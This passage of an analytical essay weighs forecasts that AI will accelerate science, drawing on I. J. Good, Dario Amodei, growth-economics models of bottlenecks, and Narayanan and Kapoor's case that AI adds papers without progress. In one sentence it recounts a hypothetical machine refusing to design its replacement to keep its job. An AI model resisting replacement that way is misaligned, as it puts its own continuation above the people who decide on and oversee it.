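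Good estimated the machine's value to the whole world and gave no separate figure for science. An earlier estimate had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at no less than 100 billion pounds. Good suggested that the machine was worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", mostly because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He added that it was uncertain whether the value was positive or negative, since the machine might also make people redundant. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or 100 million pounds, on building it. At his valuation, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify risking that sum.

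Good's remarks on memory matter more for science. He thought nobody could learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, while a computer of the early 1960s could already store that many. The hard part was recalling the right one at the right moment. A machine that could do this would escape the burden of knowledge. Good also expected the machine to use a very large artificial neural network, handle ordinary language well, and learn from reward and punishment, which describes the leading AI systems of 2026 fairly well. But he was too early in thinking it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

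### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, offers a more modest version of the argument that doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he assumes that very capable machines already exist and considers what they would do for science over the following five to ten years. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory robots or human assistants through a computer. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each copy would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work on separate problems or collaborate.

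He rejects the idea that such a country would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he asks in the same way what would become scarce once intelligence was plentiful. He lists five limits:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
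- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very intelligent machine could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **People.** Laws, clinical trial rules and habits change slowly.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by developing cell experiments that replace animal ones.

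His forecast for biology rests on a small number of important discoveries, usually new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. These come about once a year and arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks they could come at least ten times faster. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for general gene editing. Many began as small projects that few people thought promising. Because most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, machines could pursue many at once.

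A tenfold speed-up would give 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent, even though 1,000 years in ten is also 100 years per year, because some chains of experiments take several years however many researchers work on them. Ten years leaves time for such chains, with much other work done in parallel, but one year doesn't.

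Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a large trial. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about one twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. Amodei thinks a delay of about a year per drug would still allow radical change within a decade.

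The idea production function gives a rough estimate of the research effort his forecast requires. Suppose that λ is 1, β is 3, and knowledge ordinarily grows at 2 percent a year. A century of such growth multiplies knowledge by about 7.4. To grow that much in ten years, knowledge would have to grow at 20 percent a year. That would take ten times today's research effort at the start, rising to about 4,000 times by the end because ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. Effort would have to increase by more than 80 percent every year. No university system could train people that fast, so the forecast depends on machine researchers that can be copied.

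### What laboratory heads said in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei (2026) calls them a rite of passage that humanity has to survive. He returned to the benefits in September, when he said AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, Fox Business). Claude had just discovered a molecular machine that may turn out to be a new gene-editing mechanism. According to *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, the forecast depends on AI taking part in every stage of biomedical research and development.

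In November, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) quotes the remark from a widely shared clip, and TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* reports that he made it in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market launch. He was more careful in his 2024 essay. The five to ten years he predicted then would begin only once powerful AI existed, and he expected that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. He had also explained that he said little about the benefits of AI partly because companies that talk about them can look like propagandists. The November remark, made to people deciding whether to buy shares, is weaker evidence than the essay.

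Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, made a more limited forecast early in the year. In a published conversation, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he said that AI would be a tool for the next decade or so. It might make human experts 10 or 100 times more efficient, but they would still supply the hypotheses. He thought the systems of the time lacked true creativity. As a test, he proposed training one only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

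By the summer Hassabis was talking about a century of change in a decade, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report from The Paper. In October he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with every human cognitive ability, was two to three years away. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects AGI to transform scientific research first, and physics in particular. This timeline is hard to reconcile with a decade in which AI remains a tool, since a machine with all those abilities could think of its own hypotheses. Hassabis and Amodei both forecast a speed-up of about ten times, but each has a business interest in the forecast, and Amodei describes his figure as a guess.

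### Copying researchers

Ideas are getting harder to find, which would slow machine researchers too, but Genewein and colleagues reply that the number of machine researchers can grow much faster than the number of human ones. The chip industry took decades to expand its research workforce 18-fold. A company with a capable machine researcher could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Each copy would start with all of the original's knowledge.

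Cost would not hold this back for long either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of hardware and software, grows about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5, and better algorithms 3. At that rate, an 18-fold increase takes about 15 months. If spending stayed constant, effective compute would still grow at least fourfold a year, and the same increase would take about two years.

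Multiplying the workforce by 18 would have made chip progress only about three times as fast, though. In the formula, with λ at 1 and the chip industry's β of about 0.2, an 18-fold workforce available from the first day would have achieved four decades of progress in about 13 and a half years. Larger gains require the number of copies to keep rising. For as long as it rose fourfold every year, knowledge would grow by nearly 60 percent a year, even with β at 3.

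Genewein and colleagues apply their argument only to the thinking part of research. Copies of a machine researcher would still need experiments and data, and in some fields more computers would do little to produce these faster.

### When progress feeds on itself

So far, growth in machine researchers has come from companies buying computers and engineers improving them. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires the machines' own research to drive that growth.

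Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a fixed set of computers can do. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many machine researchers. Research effort S is then proportional to A, so S = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = θ (kA)^λ A^(−β) = θ k^λ A^(λ−β)

Since θ and k are constant, everything depends on the exponent λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though the number of machine researchers keeps growing. The condition for acceleration is therefore

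r = λ/β > 1

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table starts with growth of 20 percent a year and sets λ to 1:

| β | r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | A becomes infinite after 10 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | Steady exponential growth |
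| 2 | 0.5 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | A rises by the same amount each year |

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in a finite time. No real system can do this, and Genewein and colleagues expect the growth of any finite system to level off into an S-shaped curve well before that point. An r above 1 therefore predicts a period of acceleration but not its length.

The earlier figures for β put r on opposite sides of 1. Chip density, with β/λ at about 0.2, would have an r of 5, whereas the economy-wide β of 3 gives an r of one third. Neither figure describes AI software, so only evidence from AI research can show whether r exceeds 1 for AI software.

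The loop runs only through research that improves AI or the computers it uses. Doubling what biologists know about proteins would not let anyone run twice as many machine researchers. Biology's growth rate would settle towards λn/β, where n is the rate at which AI progress and investment supply the field with new researchers. Biology would accelerate while n was rising and slow down when n fell. AI research could therefore grow explosively while the other sciences received a large but temporary boost.

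The separation isn't complete. Genewein and colleagues point out that any output that saves later machines some thinking, such as a proof, a software tool or a simulator, can contribute to improvement. Materials science can also lead to better chips, and neuroscience may suggest new AI designs. But these links are indirect, and those that depend on manufacturing are slow.

### Objections to the premises

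An early objection to building an ultraintelligent machine was economic. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that, if such a machine were possible, doubling its cost would probably make it ultraintelligent. Cost is now a weaker objection. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that AI work that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under 1,000 dollars in ten years.

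A more serious doubt is whether current methods can produce such a machine. Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, contrasts Amodei, who thinks large enough versions of today's models will eventually master biological mechanisms from data, with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who thinks scaling is running into diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", the idea that models trained on human writing may be unable to form concepts that people have not already formed. They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could arrive at relativity. They reply that a great many fast copies could still achieve far more than people do, even if no single copy surpassed a human. This reply is convincing for problems that existing ideas can solve, but much less so where a new concept is needed, because every copy would lack that concept.

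Designing machines also takes more than thinking. AI researchers have to train models to test their ideas, often on very large computers, and chip designers need factories. A machine that thinks a million times faster still has to wait for the training runs and the factories. Defenders of the loop can reply that better algorithms run on existing hardware. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year, largely through many small improvements. However, human researchers found those improvements while their supply of computers was growing quickly, so the record doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve on a fixed supply.

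Good compared his machine with any individual, "however clever", but large teams build modern AI systems, using the work of a whole field. A machine could therefore outperform every person and still be unable to design a better machine by itself. Copying the machine would solve much of this problem, since a company that has one can run thousands. The machine might also be unwilling to design its replacement. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job, and he answers that it could gradually improve itself instead by acquiring new equipment.

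The premise that improvements keep coming is the least secure, and Good gave no argument for it. It fails if r is below 1. It could also fail because nobody can tell whether a new machine is better. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself, but the rules of those games determine who wins. There is no comparable measure of general intelligence, and people may not be able to judge work that is beyond them. Genewein and colleagues suggest using AI to write and run tests, but regard reliable testing of general ability above the human level as an unsolved problem. The loop should therefore work best where results are easy to check, as in programming and formal mathematics.

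Even if AI research did accelerate, other sciences might gain less than Amodei expects. His evidence that greater intelligence would speed up biology relies on hindsight. We can see now that someone could have adapted CRISPR sooner, but in 1990 nothing marked it out from thousands of other bacterial curiosities. The researchers who make repeated breakthroughs may also owe some of their success to better funding and equipment. Amodei's best reply is that enough machines could study every curiosity without knowing which one mattered, like buying every ticket in Lem's lottery. But in biology, many of those studies require laboratory experiments, so having enough machines to think about them would not be sufficient.

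## The case that the slowest step sets the pace

Good's ultraintelligent machine and Amodei's "country of geniuses" would both make thinking plentiful. The economist Martin Weitzman (1998) argued in *Recombinant Growth* that the main limit on growth is ultimately people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, not a shortage of new ideas. In his model, ideas come from combining older ideas, much as a plant-breeding station crosses existing varieties to get better ones. Each successful cross can become the parent of others, so the possibilities multiply without limit, but the capacity to work them out is limited.

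### More possible ideas than anyone can test

Charles Jones (2022) explains the arithmetic in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes, so twenty ingredients allow about a million. A laboratory that tested a million recipes a year would finish in about a year, but each new ingredient doubles the total, and testing the recipes added by the thirtieth would take more than 500 years. Most of the recipes would also be worthless, like chicken ice cream, a comparison the economist George Akerlof raised when Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar.

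In Weitzman's model, so many candidate ideas are already waiting that their number doesn't affect the growth rate, so a machine that only proposed more of them wouldn't speed up growth. Ashby had reasoned similarly about the filter in his intelligence amplifier.

Jones found it disappointing that combinations matter so little in the model, so he changed it. In his version, researchers evaluate every recipe that a growing set of ingredients allows, and excellent recipes are extremely rare. The best recipe can keep improving at a steady rate if the set of ingredients grows by a fixed percentage each year, because the number of recipes then rises much faster. If the number of recipes evaluated grew by only a fixed percentage each year, the growth rate of the best one would fall towards zero. But nobody could try 2^300 recipes one at a time. Researchers would have to rule out nearly all of them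 untried, and Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to be good at this. Weitzman's argument therefore applies mainly to machines that can generate ideas but not sort them.

### What one fast step adds to the whole

Suppose a research project takes a year. Machines speed up a share f of the work s-fold, and the rest takes as long as before. The project now takes (1 − f) + f/s years, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

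If machines do 90 percent of the work 100 times faster, the whole project goes about 9.2 times faster. If they do half the work 100 times faster, the project goes only about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast machines would raise these figures only to 10 and 2. Taking over more of the work helps much more than speeding up the same part. If machines did 99 percent of the work 100 times faster, the project would go about 50 times faster. These figures follow from Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains from running on many processors at once.

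Economists have a more general version of this argument, which they call weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts how the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. The rest of the shuttle, however good, could not make up for the seals. The economist Michael Kremer later built a model of economic development partly on that example.

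Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write total output as

Y = (Σ α_i Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y_i is the amount of task i done and α_i is its importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if all but one of the tasks become infinitely productive.

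At σ = 1/2 both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (Σ α_i / Y_i)

The terms α_i/Y_i add up to 1/Y. Let f be the fraction of that sum that comes from the tasks machines will speed up. In a competitive market, f is also those tasks' share of total cost. If machines multiply the output of these tasks by s, and all the people and equipment stay where they are, their terms shrink from f to f/s of the original sum and the other terms stay the same. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/s). This is the speed-up formula again, with shares of cost in place of shares of time.

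The table shows how much a hundredfold speed-up of some tasks adds to the whole at other elasticities:

| Elasticity σ | Machines speed up 90 percent of the work | Machines speed up half the work |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 63 | 10 |

A strict bottleneck has an elasticity of substitution of zero. The four-stage model of Agrawal and colleagues multiplies the stages together, which gives an elasticity of one, so it has no weak links in this sense. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about the value of this elasticity.

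The result also depends strongly on the assumption that people and equipment stay where they are. If everyone freed by the machines can help with the slow tasks, then at σ = 1/2 the gain rises from 9.2 to about 28 for the larger share and from 2 to about 3.3 for the smaller one. This is realistic where a step is slow because it needs a lot of labor, such as running assays, but not where the delay is biological, such as waiting for a mouse to age.

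### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They cite a survey of the literature that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures should be higher than σ because they include the effect of firms handing tasks to machines. The history of computing also supports a low value. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computing has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that the share would have risen.

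To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked Deep Research, OpenAI's AI research tool, to list essential tasks in several American industries and in private business as a whole, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. For private business, the estimated automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. The economists calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth since then. In the speed-up formula, past growth came mostly from raising f.

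These results depend heavily on the estimates from Deep Research. In one of Jones and Tonetti's checks, halving the rate at which machines took over tasks cuts the minimum gap between machines and people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

For the future, they assume society spends a fixed share of its output on research and ideas get harder to find. They set λ to 1 and β to 3, the values used for the economy in earlier sections. New ideas make machines more productive, machines take over more tasks, output rises, and research spending rises with it. The model has no separate list of research tasks, so machines take over research at the same pace as everything else.

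The long-run outcome depends on how strongly this loop reinforces itself. With β at 3, sustaining the growth of ideas takes 3 percent more research for every 1 percent gain in knowledge. In the calibration based on private business, 1 percent more knowledge eventually raises output, and therefore research, by about 2.85 percent. This is just short of the 3 percent needed for the loop to sustain itself, and growth rises slowly from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above the old trend.

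The second calibration assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. One percent more knowledge then raises output by about 6 percent, and growth accelerates until income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Even so, growth passes 6 percent a year only around 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. If people must always do some essential tasks, income never becomes infinite, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year.

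They call the numbers preliminary. In a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed a faster version of the second scenario, with growth of 13 percent, compared with just under 10 in the March paper. The gap between the two calibrations matters more than such revisions. The slow calibration is so close to the threshold that slightly stronger feedback would push it over, although the explosion would still be a long way off. The fast one starts with growth of more than 4 percent a year, about double the long-run American average.

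These figures all describe the whole economy, and science may respond differently. Jones and Tonetti calculate that making machines infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which is about a third of the economy, would raise total output by less than a fifth. Thinking surely takes up more than a third of research, so the same machines would do more for science. How much more depends on the field, and nobody has measured how much of each field's research is thinking.

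Jones also makes a historical argument, which Conversable Economist quotes. Electric light, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet transformed life over the past 150 years, and many inventions of the period automated part of research. Yet American income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. In his talk, Jones suggested that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the next to do so. In that case AI would sustain the growth of knowledge without accelerating it.

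### A tenfold limit from human insight

In the essay version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Liang (2026) builds a model around this kind of decision in *The Novelty Bottleneck*.

Liang treats a task as a long series of small decisions. In a share ν of them, the AI agent can't predict what the person in charge would want, and that person has to tell it. People also have to check the agent's work, correct its mistakes and divide the task into manageable pieces. If each of these jobs grows in proportion to the task, so does the total human effort. Better agents reduce the human work per decision, but doubling the size of the task still doubles the human work.

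In Liang's simulations, when 30 percent of a task's decisions are novel, a weaker agent needs about 0.84 units of human effort per decision. A much more capable agent that also catches most of its own errors needs 0.36. Telling the agent what to do in the novel cases accounts for 0.3 of that, and no amount of skill on routine work would remove it.

The novel share ν replaces 1 − f in the speed-up formula, so unlimited agents could make the work at most 1/ν times faster. If a tenth of science consists of human insights that must come one after another, the limit is tenfold. That would fit a century of progress into a decade, which is the slower end of Amodei's forecast for biology. Liang thinks the forecast is consistent with the model and that the sequence of insights explains why Amodei speaks of years rather than months.

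The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some value of ν, the novel share, can match almost any forecast. A share of 5 percent would give a limit of 20, and a share of 20 percent would give a limit of 5. Amodei also reached his figure differently. In his account, the machines have the insights themselves and the limits lie in the outside world. Liang's model excludes agents that pursue their own goals, and Liang treats physical delays as an additional limit.

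Liang lists the assumptions the conclusion depends on. One is that agents don't learn during a task. If an agent did learn, its chance of needing help might fall to, say, a half at the second decision, a third at the third, and so on. Over 1,000 decisions it would then ask for help about seven or eight times, whereas an agent with a constant novel share of 10 percent would ask about 100 times. Another assumption is that people have to inspect the output, which isn't true where a computer can check a proof or run tests on a program.

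### Whether the slow steps have to stay slow

Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, and their critics doubt that those tasks will limit machines for as long as the model implies. The two economists defend the fixed list by treating new methods as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Because weak links limit output in the model, adding tasks would only create more possible bottlenecks.

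But this defence also shows how a weak link can disappear. Finding the shape of a protein used to take long laboratory work, and AlphaFold turned much of it into a calculation. A step that looks like part of the slow 10 percent may be slow only because of the method people use for it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, whereas companies and laboratories have an incentive to aim their research at the steps that hold them back. If they succeed, f rises faster than it did in the past. However, many slow steps have resisted such efforts for decades, including clinical trials, which have always been worth speeding up.

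Coey also notes that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. It also omits digital workers, whose number could grow much faster than the human workforce. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. Weak links alone therefore don't rule out explosive growth, as Jones and Tonetti's own fast scenario confirms.

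A writer on the blog Bayesian Investor argues that past automation is not a guide to the effects of AI. Earlier machines each did one job, while AI systems apply what they learn from one task to others, and Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI. The writer expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030 and the economy to be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The writer also argues that the elasticity will no longer matter once people are not the weak links.

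That goes too far, because the elasticity governs how badly any scarce input holds back the rest, and the same writer expects other limits, such as energy, to replace the limit set by human labour. If capable robots arrived in 2030, Jones and Tonetti's dates would be badly wrong, because in their model only slowly improving human labour holds growth back for long. But science also has slow steps that robots can't speed up, such as waiting for cells to divide.

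### What reasoning cannot supply

DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, grants the optimists nearly everything. He supposes that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at almost every scientific task that can be done through a computer, and asks what would then limit science. He names four things:

- **Selection:** deciding which questions and proposals deserve attention.
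- **Physical access:** getting time on instruments, along with samples and observations.
- **Validation:** working out which claims the evidence supports.
- **Institutional choice:** deciding what to do about the result, and who answers for it.

DeBardeleben calls this change the scarcity inversion. Hypotheses and analyses become easy to produce, while the means of testing them stay scarce. A field that doesn't need such means can progress very quickly. He cites the degree–diameter problem, which asks for the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links and no two points are more than a given number of steps apart. Mathematicians keep a table of the best known answers to 126 versions of the problem. Between January and early October 2026, they recorded 192 improvements to 80 of the 126 entries. DeBardeleben doesn't claim that AI caused the surge, but a computer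 can both search for such networks and check them exactly, so no slow outside step delays the work.

He also raises a serious objection to his own list, which is that selection and validation are largely reasoning, so machines that reason well should make them easier too. He replies that some things can't come from reasoning at all: "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model." A telescope that was pointing elsewhere during an event can't go back and record it, and an accelerator has limited beam time. Simulations can rule out many candidates beforehand, but people can trust them only as far as past measurements have confirmed them.

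This reply is convincing about physical access, but it concedes much of the argument about selection and validation. DeBardeleben cites work finding that machines are still unreliable judges of hypotheses, but this is a weakness of current systems, and his own premise rules it out. Institutional authority is scarce for a different reason. A regulator has to answer for approving a drug, and no AI system can currently be held responsible in that way. Governments could change how they assign responsibility, but they could not supply missing measurements by law. DeBardeleben also has some interest in the answer, because he works at Los Alamos National Laboratory and concludes that the special strengths of such laboratories lie in connecting machine reasoning to experiments and protected data.

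Better reasoning can also reduce the number of measurements that science needs. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 hypotheses is true. A laboratory that tests them one at a time will need about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment instead rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, ten are enough, which makes the same laboratory 50 times as productive. A million hypotheses would take only 20 such experiments, so testing could still be manageable if the number of candidates grew sharply. But when each experiment has only two possible outcomes, no design can guarantee finding the true hypothesis among 1,000 in fewer than ten. In practice, many experiments rule out far less than half of what remains. For example, a drug's failure in one disease is weak evidence about whether a different drug will work in another.

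## The case that AI adds papers without adding progress

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* that AI could make science slower than it was before. Slow steps in research, by contrast, would only limit how much AI can speed it up. The two Princeton computer scientists use AI enthusiastically in their own research, and they say they often had to fight their intuitions while writing the essay.

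The case starts from the production-progress paradox, the growth of scientific output without matching progress. Its proponents conclude that science is short of attention, not papers, and that careers depend too much on publishing. AI makes papers easier to produce but solves neither problem, so using it to speed up production would add papers without speeding up progress.

### The production-progress paradox

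Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, a doubling roughly every 13 years. Investment in research and development by the seven biggest spenders, which include the United States and China, quadrupled between 2000 and 2021.

Narayanan and Kapoor give five lines of evidence that progress has not kept up. Two are the falling disruption index and the work of Bloom and colleagues on research productivity. Staša Milojević counted the distinct phrases in paper titles, since new ideas tend to need new terms, and found that the number stopped growing in the early 2000s. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. Matt Clancy found that about 90 percent of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 had appeared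 in the previous 20 years, compared with about half in 2015.

The Nobel evidence is weaker than it looks. The number of prizes is fixed, so if important discoveries became more frequent, a queue would form and the winning work would get older. The survey compares prizewinning discoveries one by one, so it can't show whether the number of good ones has risen. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the slowdown is clear only relative to the papers, people and money that go into science, and that the overall pace is less certain. A relative slowdown is still a paradox, but it doesn't establish that science as a whole is slowing down.

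They also doubt the usual explanation, that the easy discoveries have already been made. Physics looked nearly finished in the 1890s, shortly before a revolution, and new fields such as genetics and computer science keep supplying new easy problems. They mostly blame how science rewards people. Universities can count papers immediately but can't recognise a breakthrough until years later, so they hire and promote people who publish a lot. Peter Higgs, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the particle that bears his name, said he could not have got a job in modern academia because he would not have seemed productive enough.

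In the idea production function, this claim means that λ is close to zero or negative, so extra research effort adds little or does harm. The chip industry is a counterexample. It kept up its pace by employing 18 times as many researchers, which would hardly have worked if they had mostly hindered each other. But chip makers have customers, who soon notice when a chip doesn't work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scientists have much weaker incentives to correct their mistakes.

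### More papers for the same readers

If scientists can evaluate only a fixed number of papers, extra papers from AI lengthen the queue without increasing the number that get through. For AI to reduce progress, the extra papers would have to crowd out better ones.

Suppose a field publishes 5,000 papers a year, 50 of which contain an important new idea, and its members can carefully read 1,000. If they choose at random, they find about 10 of the 50. If AI doubles the output to 10,000 papers and the extra papers include another 50 important ones, readers still find about 10. If the extra papers include none, readers find only about 5, and the field learns less from twice as many papers. With random reading, the argument holds only if the extra papers are worse on average than the old ones.

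Johan Chu and James Evans, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, argue that scholars in very large fields fall back on papers already well cited, which makes it hard for anything new to become widely known. If they are right, adding papers to such a field could do harm even if the papers are good.

### Data leakage

Some of the extra papers will be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many errors in papers that rely on machine learning, because using it takes much less skill than noticing when it has gone wrong.

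Researchers normally set aside part of their data to test a model after training. Data leakage occurs when the model can exploit a pattern that exists only because of how the researchers collected or prepared the data, so it does better in the test than in real use. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of new cases right but has memorised every case it trained on. If 30 percent of the test cases are duplicates of training cases, its measured accuracy is 72 percent.

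*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight types of leakage. In the crudest, researchers test the model on the same data they trained it on. Other types are easier to miss. One study predicted which patients had high blood pressure using data that included whether they took drugs for it. In another, researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue samples, but used samples from the same patients for both training and testing.

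Kapoor and Narayanan found 294 affected papers in 17 fields by collecting existing specialist reviews. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, based on 41 reviews. Twenty of the reviews give the number of papers examined, and together they found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55 percent. The share in machine-learning research generally could be lower, since reviewers tend to look where they suspect trouble, and a single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560. It could also be higher, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

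In one case, leakage produced a false finding. Political scientists believed that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined the four papers behind this belief and found leakage in all of them. After they corrected it, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better.

Such errors can last for years. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that collected more than 600 citations before anyone discovered leakage in it. Referees rarely look at code, and often it isn't available to them. Of 1,800 biomedical papers that promised to share data and code, 93 percent failed to do so.

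People made most of these mistakes before chatbots existed. Easier tools may lead to more of them, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But an AI system that writes the analysis might separate training and test data more reliably than the average biologist, and their essay has no data on which effect is larger.

### Higher output and a lost signal of quality

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that AI raises output. It covers 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its wording with the originals, and used the differences to flag later abstracts as probably AI-assisted. They treated an author's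 first flagged paper as the moment of adoption, then compared the author's output before and after it with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

Researchers who adopted AI increased their output by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN. Across groups of authors, the gains ranged from 23.7 percent for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3 percent for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. Kusumegi and colleagues think AI helps most where writing in English takes the most effort.

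*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows, however, that dating adoption by a researcher's first flagged paper, as these studies do, can produce an apparent rise in output where there was none. Imagine researchers who post one paper a month on average, and a detector that flags 30 percent of all papers at random. The month before a researcher's first flagged paper cannot contain a flagged paper. Months without flagged papers tend to have fewer papers, so that month averages only 0.7. The months after the first flagged paper average 1, so output appears to jump by 43 percent although nobody has changed anything.

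Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the arXiv analysis and found a rise in output of about 43 percent. But they also found a rise when the flags couldn't reflect AI use. It averaged about 45 percent when they flagged papers containing the words "data", "paper" or "find", and was about 35 percent when they flagged papers at random. Even the AI detector produced a rise of about 12 percent on papers from before ChatGPT existed. They don't deny that AI may raise output, but the figures of 23.7 to 89.3 percent are no longer good evidence that it does. This false rise also grows with the share of papers flagged, so it may explain part of the difference between groups.

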